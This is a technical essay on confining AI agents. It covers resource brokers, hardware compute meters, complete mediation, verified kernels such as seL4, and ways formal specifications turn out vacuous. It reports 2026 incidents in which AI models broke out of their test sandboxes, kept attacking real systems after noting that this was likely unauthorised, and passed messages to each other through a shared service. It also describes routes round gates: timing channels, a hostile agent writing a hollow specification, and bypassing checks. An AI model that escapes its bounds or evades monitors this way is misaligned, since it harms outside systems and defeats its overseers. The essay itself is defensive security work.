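A ledger of what an agent uses can miss what the agent gains. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only server. The agent orders the right product from the right seller at the right price, so the payment passes every check, but the server arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.

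A money ledger also does not record free acquisitions. If the policy allows one helper agent, an agent can sign up under four names and get four free helpers without any change to the ledger. An agent can also buy a credential, get a refund and buy a second one. If the first credential still works, the agent holds two, but the ledger shows the price of one.

Zhu and Wang therefore separate acquiring a resource from gaining permission to use it:

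1. The agent proposes the acquisition.
2. The ledger reserves whatever it may cost.
3. A broker, which is trusted software between the agent and the provider, sends the request.
4. The broker puts whatever arrives in quarantine and keeps any password or key to itself.
5. The broker checks with the provider what the resource can actually do. If it can't establish some fact, it assumes the worst case, and if it can't find a safe worst case, the resource stays in quarantine.
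6. The broker checks the resource together with everything the agent already holds. If the combination is permitted, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker.

The rules in step 6 can limit combinations of resources as well as totals. For example, a policy can let an agent hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing, but not both. The rules must be downward closed, meaning that if they permit a collection of resources, they also permit any smaller or weaker collection. A refund frees no capacity until the broker has evidence that the old resource no longer works. A new grant from the same issuer to the same controller under the same policy doesn't reset the count.

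Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 constructed cases covering paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, credentials and helper agents. It accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six simpler checks, including one based only on the amount spent, accepted all 60, but they had built the cases to satisfy those checks. In a further test with Docker containers (isolated environments for running programs), both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorisation. No AI model chose the actions in that test. The results show that the software follows its rules, but not how often real agents would acquire resources in these ways.

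Getting the facts for step 5 may be the biggest practical obstacle. Zhu and Wang looked for 39 pieces of information in each of 32 extracts from public protocols and an evaluation of AI agents. Of the 1,248 possible entries, 1,230 were unavailable, and no extract supplied everything the broker would need. An operator would therefore need special software for each provider. The broker also can't count resources it doesn't detect, such as an account that the agent persuades a person to open for it.

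### Limits built into chips

Everything described so far runs in software that the machine's owner can remove. If someone copies a model to another machine, the ledger doesn't go with it. A limit built into the chip would be harder to avoid.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes such limits as part of a much larger plan. Powerful AI would run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, on hardware that blocks any other code. An AI system could write both the program and the proof. People would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, and one existing checker has just 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed programs to be conventional code extracted from neural networks, because the networks are too messy to verify. They list automating that extraction as an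 open problem.

They call this the only path to controllable AI. They argue that computers have finitely many states, so a safety property with no proof must have a violation, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. The argument works for a finite formal model, but a real chip can fail in ways the model leaves out. They acknowledge this by listing a formal account of tampering among the unsolved problems.

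Their proposal for throttling AI is much simpler and doesn't depend on the rest. Chips would need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens (digital credits, not units of text) to keep running. They call this a "crypto drip" and credit the idea to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would divide them among its chips. If the tokens expire quickly, nobody can stockpile them, and the regulator can shut the project down by issuing no more. This is safer than relying on a shutdown command, because a lost message stops the chip instead of letting it continue. But anyone who interrupts the supply can stop every legitimate service that depends on it.

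*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar system that combines a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip uses the matching public key, stored in memory that nobody can alter, to reject forgeries. The meter might count clock cycles or energy, and the chip slows down or stops when the licence runs out. Computers already use a related signature check when they start up, but the paper describes research on AI licences as early-stage.

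Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three ways to build the meter:

- **Many small blocks.** Each block controls part of the chip and counts down a usage allowance. Ten thousand blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors would add less than 1% to Nvidia's H100 chip, but they would lie exposed across its surface.
- **One guarded processor.** A separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has yet published what it would cost in speed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this design and mentions limits on total training computation as one use.
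- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations. Adapting these counters would be cheapest, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against an attacker, because the counters are accessible through the chip's firmware and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

Ansari found no working prototype of a chip meter suitable for this purpose. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, followed by another four years before enough chips have it. If work had begun in April 2026, when his paper appeared, enough chips would have the meter in late 2031 at the earliest.

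Legislation has focused on where chips are. The US Chip Security Act would require location checks and reports of suspected smuggling, and would have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. None of the provisions the article lists would limit how much a chip can compute. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in late 2026 that congressional leaders had approved adding the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed.

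Even a perfect meter would cover only the chips that contain it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that an issuer could disable stolen chips by refusing to renew their licences, but notes that malicious users might illegally obtain chips without the mechanism. Millions of chips already in use have no such meter, and better algorithms will let their owners do more with them each year.

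## Making every effect pass through the gate

Like a meter built into a chip, a gate has no control over what goes round it. Let X be the set of effects that a deployed system has on the outside world, G the effects that the gate permitted, and A the effects that the policy allows. A proof about the gate shows that G ⊆ A. Complete mediation is the separate condition that X ⊆ G. With both,

X ⊆ G ⊆ A,

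so every effect obeys the policy. If the agent finds one route round the gate, X contains an effect outside G and the conclusion fails, although the proof about the gate is still correct.

Moon and Varshney assume in their containment theorem that every effect passes through the gate. Wu and colleagues likewise treat this condition, complete mediation, as a property of the deployment that correct decision logic can't establish.

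An engineer can test whether mediation is complete by drawing a diagram of the system's components, with an arrow from each one to everything it can send data to or change. The engineer marks every component that runs code the agent can influence, then deletes the gate from the diagram. If a path still leads from a marked component to the outside world, mediation is incomplete. For the coding agent, the marked components include the test suite, which can run code the agent wrote, so something below the gate has to confine the test suite.

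### Down through the layers

Suppose the coding agent uses a gate built like the PocketFlow one, inside a Docker container on a Linux server, with an ordinary network filter.

| Layer | Proved | Tested, audited or assumed | What a fault could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action parser | Nothing | That it turns text into a typed action and does nothing else | The order of events, since text could take effect before the gate checks it |
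| Agent framework | The control loop that contains the gate | Plug-ins and any other code around the loop | The rule that tools run only after a check |
| Language runtime | Nothing | The Python interpreter and its libraries | The separation between the gate and other code in its process |
| Sandbox | Nothing | Docker and its settings | The limits on what the test suite can read, change or contact |
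| Operating-system kernel | Nothing | Linux | Every separation between programs, including the one that protects the ledger |
| Network filter | Nothing | The filter and its rules | The last barrier to data leaving the machine |
| Hardware | Nothing | The processor and memory | Everything above |

The guarantee requires the parser to have no effects of its own, but not to interpret the model's text correctly. If the parser misreads a request to read notes.txt as a request to read report.txt, the gate still checks the result, so the agent gets the wrong file but stays within the policy. A parser that evaluates the model's text as Python, however, could run a command before the gate receives anything.

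Framework faults are common. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 arbitrary-code-execution flaws in 11 agent frameworks. Such a flaw is worse in a Python program, because any code in the process can open a file or network connection directly. Moon and Varshney's theorem excludes direct Python calls, calls to code in other languages, and any file or network access the process already has.

An engineer can reduce this exposure by running the gate as a separate process that has the only copy of the upload credential and the only network connection. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the agent's process then cannot upload anything directly. The engineer still has to trust whatever keeps the two processes apart.

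Layers also protect each other only if they can fail separately. To leak a file, the test suite has to get past both the sandbox and the network filter. One kernel flaw may defeat both if they run on the same Linux kernel, but the attacker needs a second flaw if the filter runs on another machine.

Hardware faults can raise a ceiling even when the program obeys every rule of the ledger and has no operation that raises it. The Rowhammer attack reads some memory cells so intensively that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A ceiling of 100 is 01100100 in binary, and if the first bit flips, it becomes 228.

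### seL4, a kernel with a proof

Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026) estimates in *seL4*, based on typical error rates, that systems of this size contain thousands of faults. seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs outside the kernel. The kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines, few enough for its developers to prove that the code is correct.

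The proofs build on one another:

- **Functional correctness** means that the C code behaves exactly as its specification states.
- **Integrity** means that a program can't change data without authorisation.
- **Availability** means that a program can't interfere with another's access to resources.
- **Confidentiality** means that a program can't learn another's information without authorisation.
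- **Binary correctness** means that the machine code behaves as the C code does. A separate tool checks the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The middle three are proofs about the specification. Functional correctness extends them to the C code, and binary correctness extends them to the program that runs. This is refinement, as in PocketFlow, but on a much larger scale.

The availability proof relies on a rule much like the ledger's. After start-up, seL4 has no memory of its own to allocate. For the kernel to create an object, such as a new thread, the requesting program has to supply the memory from its own share, so one program can't exhaust another's memory by making requests.

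Heiser reports that the first proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new tools. The proofs have since grown to 1.3 million lines, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet*.

Heiser also reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Mainstream kernels are about a thousand times larger than a microkernel. If their specifications were larger in the same proportion, then by this rule verifying one would take a million times the work, or 11 million person-years. The estimate is crude, and proof automation may reduce it greatly, but it explains why the developers made the kernel small first.

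The record since then supports the verification effort. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. Over the same period, people have found defects in the start-up code, in assumptions about hardware and compilers, and in versions of seL4 that the proofs don't cover. The Foundation promotes seL4, so it isn't neutral, but the code and proofs are public. The comparison is unusually informative because much the same developers wrote the verified and unverified code.

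### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good model for any statement of a trusted base, because it lists each assumption and often gives its size:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
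- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- The conditions that justify the model of the kernel's own memory access are complete. The proof checker can't confirm this, and the Foundation says plainly that readers have to trust its engineers here.
- Devices that can write to memory directly, such as many network cards, don't overwrite the kernel.

The assumption about devices matters for a gate that sends uploads, because a faulty driver could instruct the network card to overwrite the kernel's memory. The driver therefore needs a proof too. That may be feasible, since Heiser describes an Ethernet driver with 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Gus O'Hanley of the company Galois reports verifying an existing Ethernet driver written in C. The team used simplified stand-ins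 for the calls to seL4, so the driver's proof isn't yet connected to the kernel's.

### Timing channels

The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing, as the Foundation acknowledges. Suppose the coding agent's tests have read a secret and can't use the network, but share a processor with a program that can. The tests can send a 1 by filling the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, or a 0 by leaving it alone. The other program measures how long its own memory reads take, and slow reads mean 1. No message passes between them, so a gate has nothing to refuse. At 100 bits a second, a 16-character password stored in 128 bits would leak in less than two seconds.

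*Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) argued that operating systems should prevent such leaks just as they stop programs from reading each other's memory. The experimental version of seL4 gives each group of programs its own copy of the kernel and performs protective operations whenever the processor switches between copies.

Proving that this works is difficult because the original proofs have no concept of time, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains. The paper predicted that a proof would be possible for hardware that meets a suitable contract with the operating system. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) builds on the existing confidentiality proofs, which assume that groups of programs run in a fixed order, each in a fixed time slice. At the 2026 summit, Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney described the verification as still ongoing, though a new approach had removed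 the main cause of conflicts with the older proofs.

Even with a finished proof, an agent could still leak information through the timing of permitted actions. It could upload a harmless report at an even minute to signal 0 and at an odd minute to signal 1. The gate can narrow this channel by releasing uploads on a fixed schedule, but the agent could still signal by choosing whether to upload.

### A verified kernel in the wrong configuration

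June Andronick, who leads the seL4 Foundation, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 isn't necessarily verified, and that building on a verified kernel doesn't guarantee that the whole system enforces isolation.

Her warning about downloads concerns the version of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness as the only verified property on 64-bit x86 processors, the type in most servers. On 64-bit Arm, the company Proofcraft has completed the confidentiality proof, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. The proofs apply only when the kernel uses a single processor core, and nearly all modern servers have many. They also don't yet cover the version of seL4 that can limit a program's processor time, for example to 2 microseconds in every 10. Heiser expects a proof for that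 version in 2027.

The other warning is that seL4's proofs don't guarantee that the engineer has connected the programs safely. Like Odersky and colleagues' Scala system, seL4 controls access through capabilities, including access to channels between programs. Suppose the engineer divides the coding agent's system into four parts: the agent, the gate, a virtual machine for the tests, and the network driver. Only the gate has a channel to the driver. Then somebody gives the test machine a channel to the driver too, because some tests need to download software. Every theorem about seL4 is still true, since the kernel enforces the capabilities it was given, but the tests can now send data anywhere without going through the gate.

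The engineer can describe the intended capabilities in a language called capDL. On configurations that support it, a verified program reads the description at start-up and sets up the system to match. This rules out a mismatch between the description and the running system. It doesn't help if the description itself includes the extra channel, so someone still has to run the deleted-gate test on the description.

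It may be most practical to run a verified gate on a separate small computer. seL4 has no built-in file system or network software, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Its use for changing server workloads is at the prototype stage, according to Guangtao Zhu's abstract for the 2026 summit. The agent could keep running on an ordinary server whose only connection is to a single-core machine that runs seL4 and the gate. An agent that exploited a flaw in the server's Linux kernel would then control the server but not its connection to the outside.

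### Two boundary failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes could reach a shared internal service for installing software, which had its own internet access. The assumption of complete mediation failed because a path to the outside ran through a component that wasn't a gate.

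Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported. The test environments were misconfigured and did not provide the intended isolation.

Both cases show why a boundary shouldn't depend on the model's judgement. Campus Technology relays a report that one older Claude model continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably a real system. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but the intrusion continued.

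Neither company reports trying a verified gate, so we can only infer whether one would have prevented these incidents. The answer depends on where the gate is placed. A gate on the agent's tool calls would probably have made little difference. An agent needs a general command shell to show its hacking skills, so the allowlist would have included "run any command", and the allowlist theorem would have held throughout the attack.

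A gate between the sandboxes and the software service could have helped much more. It might have permitted only one action, fetching a named version of a package from a fixed list, and written each request itself instead of forwarding what the agent sent. OpenAI reports that agents used the service to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, neither of which is the permitted action. Agents could still have exploited flaws in the sandbox or sent faint signals through their choice of package. Alternatively, OpenAI could have copied the packages into each sandbox in advance and removed the connection, which requires no proof.

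In Anthropic's incidents, a gate with a correct list of hosts would have refused the connections. But someone who misconfigures a network could misconfigure the list too. Verified initialisation would have helped only if the written description was right and the running system differed from it.

The test in the July incident had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. According to OpenAI, the agents mainly responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning. A lower token ceiling would presumably have stopped many of them before they tried such drastic methods. However, agents could use the messages to continue each other's work. If n agents each have a ceiling of C tokens and can share results, a single attack can use up to n × C tokens. A ceiling on each run therefore limits the effort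 behind one attack only if the runs are separate, which again depends on complete mediation.

### What an assessor should ask for

Someone assessing a claim that a gate confines an agent should begin with an inventory of channels. It should come from the running system, not the design documents, since an extra connection may appear only in the former. For the coding agent, it would include:

- the tool calls, and anything else the agent's process can call directly;
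- every network connection from the agent or its tests, including the lookups that turn a domain name into an address;
- every internal service they can reach, and everything that service can reach in turn;
- credentials in files, settings or memory;
- files that another program will later run or obey, such as build scripts;
- stores shared with other agents, including caches, logs and long-term memory;
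- timing and other side channels;
- the text that people read.

Each entry needs to record whether the gate controls the channel, something else closes it, or the operator accepts the risk. The entry on internal services would have been the important one at OpenAI.

The assessor should then ask for a written list of the trusted base, giving each component's version, size and purpose. If the claim includes a verified kernel, the document should name the processor, the number of cores and the properties proved for that exact configuration. It should also cover the systems that store secrets and issue credentials, which Dehghantanha counts as part of the trusted base. He also counts the model's weights and system prompt. The guarantee about the gate doesn't depend on them, but if an operator also relies on the model to write honest reports, the document should state that the operator is trusting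 the model.

Each layer without a proof instead needs a record of who tested it, when, with what access, and what has changed since. A harmless program inside the sandbox can try every channel in the inventory, and do so again after each change to the system. As with Anderson's tiger teams, these tests can prove that a channel is open but not that it is closed.

The evidence should also show how quickly the operator would notice a failure and who would act. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and the security alert that led to the full investigation came 54 days later, on 19 July. An internal team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes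 several missed warnings.

Independent reviews are valuable, but the assessor should check their scope. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the July incident. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began six weeks after the boundary first failed and ended six days before the alert.

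## Checking the specification and keeping the proof current

An assessor who has a full inventory of channels still has to read the specification. A proof checker confirms that a program meets its specification, but a specification can be so weak that every program meets it.

### A rule about an empty list

Suppose the formal model of the coding agent's gate has a list called `uploads`, which records the host of each upload. The specification requires every recorded host to be an approved one:

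```
forall h :: h in uploads ==> h in allowed_hosts
```

An engineer later wants to record the report's name as well, so she adds a second list, `sent`, and changes the Upload step to write there instead. Nobody updates the rule, which still checks the old list. That list now stays empty for the whole run, so the rule always holds, because any statement about every member of an empty list is true.

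The proof still works by induction, because the rule holds for the empty list at the start and no step adds anything to the list. The induction never uses the gate's check on the host, so if somebody deleted that check, the proof checker would still accept the program, which could then upload a report to files.attacker.example.

Logicians call such a rule vacuously true. A rule can also be vacuous because its assumptions contradict each other. Certora makes a verifier for blockchain programs, and its *Checking Specifications* gives the example of a rule that starts with a condition the program can never meet. No run gets past that condition, so whatever the rule asserts afterwards counts as proved. Certora's tool tests for this by adding `assert false` to the end of each rule. Any run that reaches this statement violates it, so the verifier should report a failure. Certora's *Common Pitfalls*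 explains that if the verifier doesn't report one, the original success was meaningless.

This test wouldn't catch the empty list. The coding agent's runs reach the end of the rule, so the verifier correctly rejects `assert false`, even though `uploads` is empty in every run.

### Damaging the proof on purpose

Moon and Varshney put each specification for PocketFlow through three checks before the final proof:

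- **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to parse the specification and check its types within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The software guts the proof by removing almost all of the invariant and emptying the lemmas. Dafny must reject the result. If it accepted a gutted proof, the theorem would demand almost nothing.
- **Discrimination.** A language model plants a plausible mistake in the proof file, and Dafny must reject that version too.

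The last two checks change only the proof file. The main theorem and the trusted definitions around it stay exactly the same.

The coding agent's hollow upload rule could pass all three checks. Its specification also limits the number of steps, which does need a real proof. Emptying the proof leaves the step limit unproved, so Dafny rejects it and the vacuity check passes. Dafny also rejects the proof when a mistake is planted in the step counter. Because the upload rule needed no proof, neither test shows whether it is hollow.

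Each clause therefore needs its own reachability check. For a rule about every member of a list, the engineer looks for a permitted run in which the list has at least one member. Here she would propose an upload to reports.example.org, then check `uploads` and find it still empty, which exposes the fault. Moon and Varshney recommend a check of this kind, but their pipeline doesn't yet include one.

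Another test is to reverse the rule. In *IronSpec* (2024), Goldweber, Yu and colleagues presented a set of tools that test specifications, partly by making small changes to them, such as replacing "is in" with "is not in". For the coding agent, the reversed rule would state that no recorded host is on the approved list. If the verifier accepts both the rule and its reverse, the record of hosts must always be empty.

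Even a rule that passes these tests can have gaps. Suppose the agent gains a bulk upload action that doesn't write to `uploads`. Single uploads still fill the list, so the rule isn't vacuous, but it doesn't cover bulk uploads. The engineer can find this gap by deleting the gate's checks one at a time and rerunning the proof, which should fail each time. In this case, the proof would still pass without the host check on bulk uploads.

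*MutDafny* (2025) automates this approach for Dafny by introducing faults into the code and flagging any faulty program that still verifies. CertiK's *The Move Prover* describes how the security company found a bad specification by hand in the same way. The company deliberately put a bug into a program, and the buggy version still verified.

Some surviving faults are harmless, such as a change to the wording of a log message, and someone has to separate these from the ones that matter. Goldweber and colleagues reduce this work by changing the specification instead of the code. Specifications are shorter, and software can often discard changed versions that are no stricter than the original. If the program also meets a stricter version, the original permits some behaviour that the program doesn't have. A person then decides whether the specification should permit it.

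### Specifications written with and without sight of the code

A language model that can read a program may write a specification that just describes what the program does, which would accept any mistake already in the code. Moon and Varshney's pipeline therefore hides the program from the model that writes the safety properties. That model receives only a description of the interface and a template with fields for file reads, tool calls and steps. A later stage reads the code to build the formal model, but it can't weaken the properties.

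To test this barrier, they compared specifications written with and without it for their two workflows. Runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens because the model also had to read the code.

The template suited the file-reading workflow, and the barrier made little difference there. Without the barrier, the specification contained a few traces of the code, such as comments quoting particular lines, but it was not hollow.

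The other workflow retrieves documents before answering. The program records them in a list called `docs_read` and checks them against `allowed_docs`. The template had neither field, and its closest equivalents were `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

With the barrier, the model wrote a specification that treated each document as a tool call. Reading a document added an entry to `tool_calls`, and that entry had to be in `allowed_tools`. The names were misleading, but the rule did restrict which documents the agent could read.

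Without the barrier, the model left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step because `docs_read` had no place in the template. The rule about tool calls therefore applied to a list that was always empty. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three checks.

With so few runs, the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how often. It also doesn't show that hiding the code is enough. Anyone reading the specification written without seeing the code has to know that "tool" means "document", and a mistake in that translation could make the proof irrelevant to the real program.

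A careful human reader might have caught the hollow rule. A comment in the generated specification stated that the workflow had no allowlist for tools, which should lead a reader to ask what restricts its documents. The best reader is probably someone who wrote neither the code nor the specification and who starts from a list of things the agent must never do. For each item, the reader should be able to find the clause that forbids it and an example of an action that the clause rules out.

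### Faults in verified systems

Goldweber and colleagues applied their tools to six real systems with published proofs and found ten faults in the specifications, all of which the systems' developers confirmed. A simple scan for rules that ignore a program's input or leave part of its output unrestricted led to five of them.

A specification can be too weak to rule out a useless program. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Amazon's verified encryption library had a similar weakness, because its specification would have accepted an encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message.

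The actual programs behind those five faults appeared to be correct, but a later edit could break one of them without making its proof fail.

A fault can also reach a running system. In January 2022, a researcher reported a flaw in Notional, a lending service on Ethereum, that counted some collateral twice. According to Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*, he showed on a local copy of the blockchain that an attacker could take all 26.2 million units of the digital currency DAI in one market. Notional had been through three audits and a formal verification, but Goldweber and colleagues report that part of its specification was vacuous.

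Faulty specifications are only one source of bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A line break inside a client's request made the server run a second command |
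| Specification | 2 | A test asserted a condition that it had just checked, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching the verified systems for bugs, including a specific search for protocol bugs, and found no protocol bugs. By comparison, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in a year across four widely used unverified systems. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs suggests that the proofs worked where they applied.

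The connecting code matters most for a gate, because it includes the parser and the code that carries out an upload. In the line break example, the software used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for them inside a client's text. A gate with the same fault could approve one upload and send two. The interfaces where Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, so testing them thoroughly is practical. Their testing tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

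The other specification bug was an omission. The IronFleet system included code to ignore duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. Changing seven lines disabled the feature, and the program still verified. Fonseca and colleagues also proved that the specification allowed a counter to reach any value after a single operation. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and had never meant to promise that duplicate requests would be ignored. In a payment ledger, this omission would be serious because one approved payment could go out twice.

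The bug in the build tool was worse, because it made the verifier's result worthless. When the prover crashed, the tool read an earlier message reporting no errors and built the program anyway, even if the program asserted "false". An engineer can guard against this by including a false statement in every build and stopping the release if the tools accept it.

### What AI-written proofs save

Proof has traditionally required a lot of expert work, and not only for kernels such as seL4. Amazon spent four years building a verified authorisation engine in Dafny, according to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*.

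Language models can now do some of this work, as they did for PocketFlow and Tether. The task suits a model because the checker rejects failed attempts, so the model can retry without a person reading every version. The same is true of finding a stronger invariant, such as the extra clause that the proof about the variable ceiling needed.

A badly chosen specification produces no such signal. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, notes that software can check a program against a specification, but no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches what the user wanted. People express their intentions informally, so there is nothing exact to compare the specification with. A model can draft the specification and suggest test cases, but somebody still has to decide whether they are right.

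Checking the specification and keeping the proof current may be most of the work. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) estimates that writing good invariants, the properties a program should satisfy, is 80% of the work. If so, a model that found every proof instantly would save at most a fifth of it. The figure is a rule of thumb from a security company that sells help with writing invariants, so it is weak evidence.

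Trail of Bits also argues that most projects should begin with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. A verifier can fail on complex programs, or engineers may have to simplify the code so much that the proof no longer covers the original program. The company used a fuzzer to reproduce two well-known bugs that formal verification had found in financial software, both within minutes.

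This is good evidence that fuzzing takes little effort, but weaker evidence that it can replace proof. The bugs were already known, so the testers knew which properties to check. Fuzzing can also miss rare inputs, as it did with the bug that made Cedar's validator run forever, and an agent trying to get around a gate may search for such inputs. A small gate or ledger is simple enough to both fuzz and prove. The engineer can fuzz the properties first to expose many mistakes quickly, then prove the ones that pass.

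### When the confined system writes its own specification

Suppose the operator asks the coding agent to write and prove the specification for its own gate. An agent with bad goals could write the rule about `uploads`, make sure nothing ever filled that list, and still supply a valid proof.

Advocates of AI-written proofs, including Tegmark and Omohundro, argue that nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small independent program can check it. This is a good answer to the worry about false proofs. But the checker establishes only that the proof supports the statement, so it would also accept a valid proof of the hollow rule, which is true.

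A small checker is still valuable because a hostile author might also look for bugs in the verifier. Fonseca and colleagues point out that bugs in verification tools matter more when the programmer is an adversary. Dafny has a large verifier and several compilers, and *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)* explains that its developers test these tools instead of proving them correct, since proving a single set of such tools correct can take experts decades.

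The statement needs different protection: it must be kept out of the agent's control. Moon and Varshney do part of this by letting their repair stage change only the proof file when a proof fails, so it can't get the proof to pass by weakening the main theorem.

However, the language models in their pipeline also write the relations that link states and events in the detailed model to those in the abstract one. The paper lists these relations in the trusted base, because a wrong one can make the theorem describe something other than the real gate. A language model also chooses the planted mistake for the discrimination check, and it could let a weak specification pass by planting a mistake that any specification would catch.

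An operator can let a model write as much of the proof as it likes, provided that people control the following:

- the policy, in a form short enough to read in full;
- the definitions of every action, field and event that the policy mentions;
- the relations between the abstract and detailed models;
- the choice of which checks to delete and which faults to plant.

Using a separate model to draft these parts helps if the first model is hostile, but both models may make the same mistake. The people who approve these parts should also write some examples of forbidden actions before they see any draft. Otherwise they may check only whether the specification looks reasonable.

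### What a change requires

A proof applies to one version of a program, and agents and their tools change often. Repeated change can also make proof worth the effort. Amazon's authorisation engine handles a billion requests a second. When its engineers change the code, they run the verifier to check that it still meets the specification. They report that they can now deploy improvements with confidence that existing customers will see no unintended difference.

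This works only if the specification is strong. The seven-line change to IronFleet would have passed such a review. A rule that is too weak may do no harm for years while the code happens to be right, and then let the first bad edit through.

How much proof work a change needs depends on which component changes.

| Change | Proof work | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| New host on the list | None, if the theorem holds for any list | Check who owns the host |
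| New rule in the policy | Prove that every action preserves it | Run the reachability and deletion tests on it |
| New action | Prove that it preserves every clause of the invariant | Extend the parser and update the inventory of channels |
| New code behind an existing tool name | None for the gate | Review the tool and record a new digest |
| New verifier version | Rerun every proof and repair any that fail | Confirm that the verifier still rejects a false statement |
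| New compiler or Python version | None for the source code | Rebuild the program and repeat its tests |
| New sandbox, kernel or network settings | None, unless that layer has its own proof | Repeat the tests for routes round the gate |
| New AI model | None for the gate | Repeat the tests of every unproved layer |

Changes that require no proof work, such as a new option on a permitted tool, can be the most dangerous, because every proof about the gate still passes.

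The list is easier to change between runs than during one. Moon and Varshney's theorem holds for any workspace folder, list of tools and step limit, but it assumes that these stay the same throughout the run. If the coding agent uploads a report to a listed host and the operator then removes that host, the rule that every recorded host is on the list becomes false, even though the upload was permitted when it happened. The engineer can avoid this by restating the rule so that it checks each upload against the list in force at that step, and then proving the restated rule.

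Upgrading the verifier can also make a correct program stop verifying. Many verifiers rely on a solver that searches for an answer within a time limit, and a new version may search in a different order and run out of time. The gate is as safe as it was before the upgrade, but the team can't release a new version of the gate with a current proof until somebody repairs the old proof. Keeping the old verifier until the repair is finished is safer than switching off the failing proof.

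The theorem about the gate still holds when the operator replaces the AI model, but the sandbox and the parser were tested by having particular people and models try to break them. A more capable model may succeed where they failed, so the operator should repeat the tests with the new model before giving it access. If the new model also drafts specifications, the engineer should run the vacuity, reachability and deletion tests on everything it writes, however well the previous model did.

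## Extending the guarantee from actions to their consequences

Even a specification with no hollow or missing rules can cover only the system's actions, not their consequences. Suppose the coding agent may edit a web server's settings file, and the operator wants a guarantee that the website stays up. The gate controls what the agent writes to the file, but whether the site stays up also depends on the server, which the gate's state doesn't include.

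### What a proof about consequences needs

To prove anything about the website, the engineer needs a model of the environment. In a simple model, the server has 16 gigabytes of memory and runs only if its settings require no more than that. The engineer also needs a specification over the environment's states, which in this case is that the site is up at every step. Finally, a verifier has to show that, in the model, no permitted edit leads to a state where the site is down.

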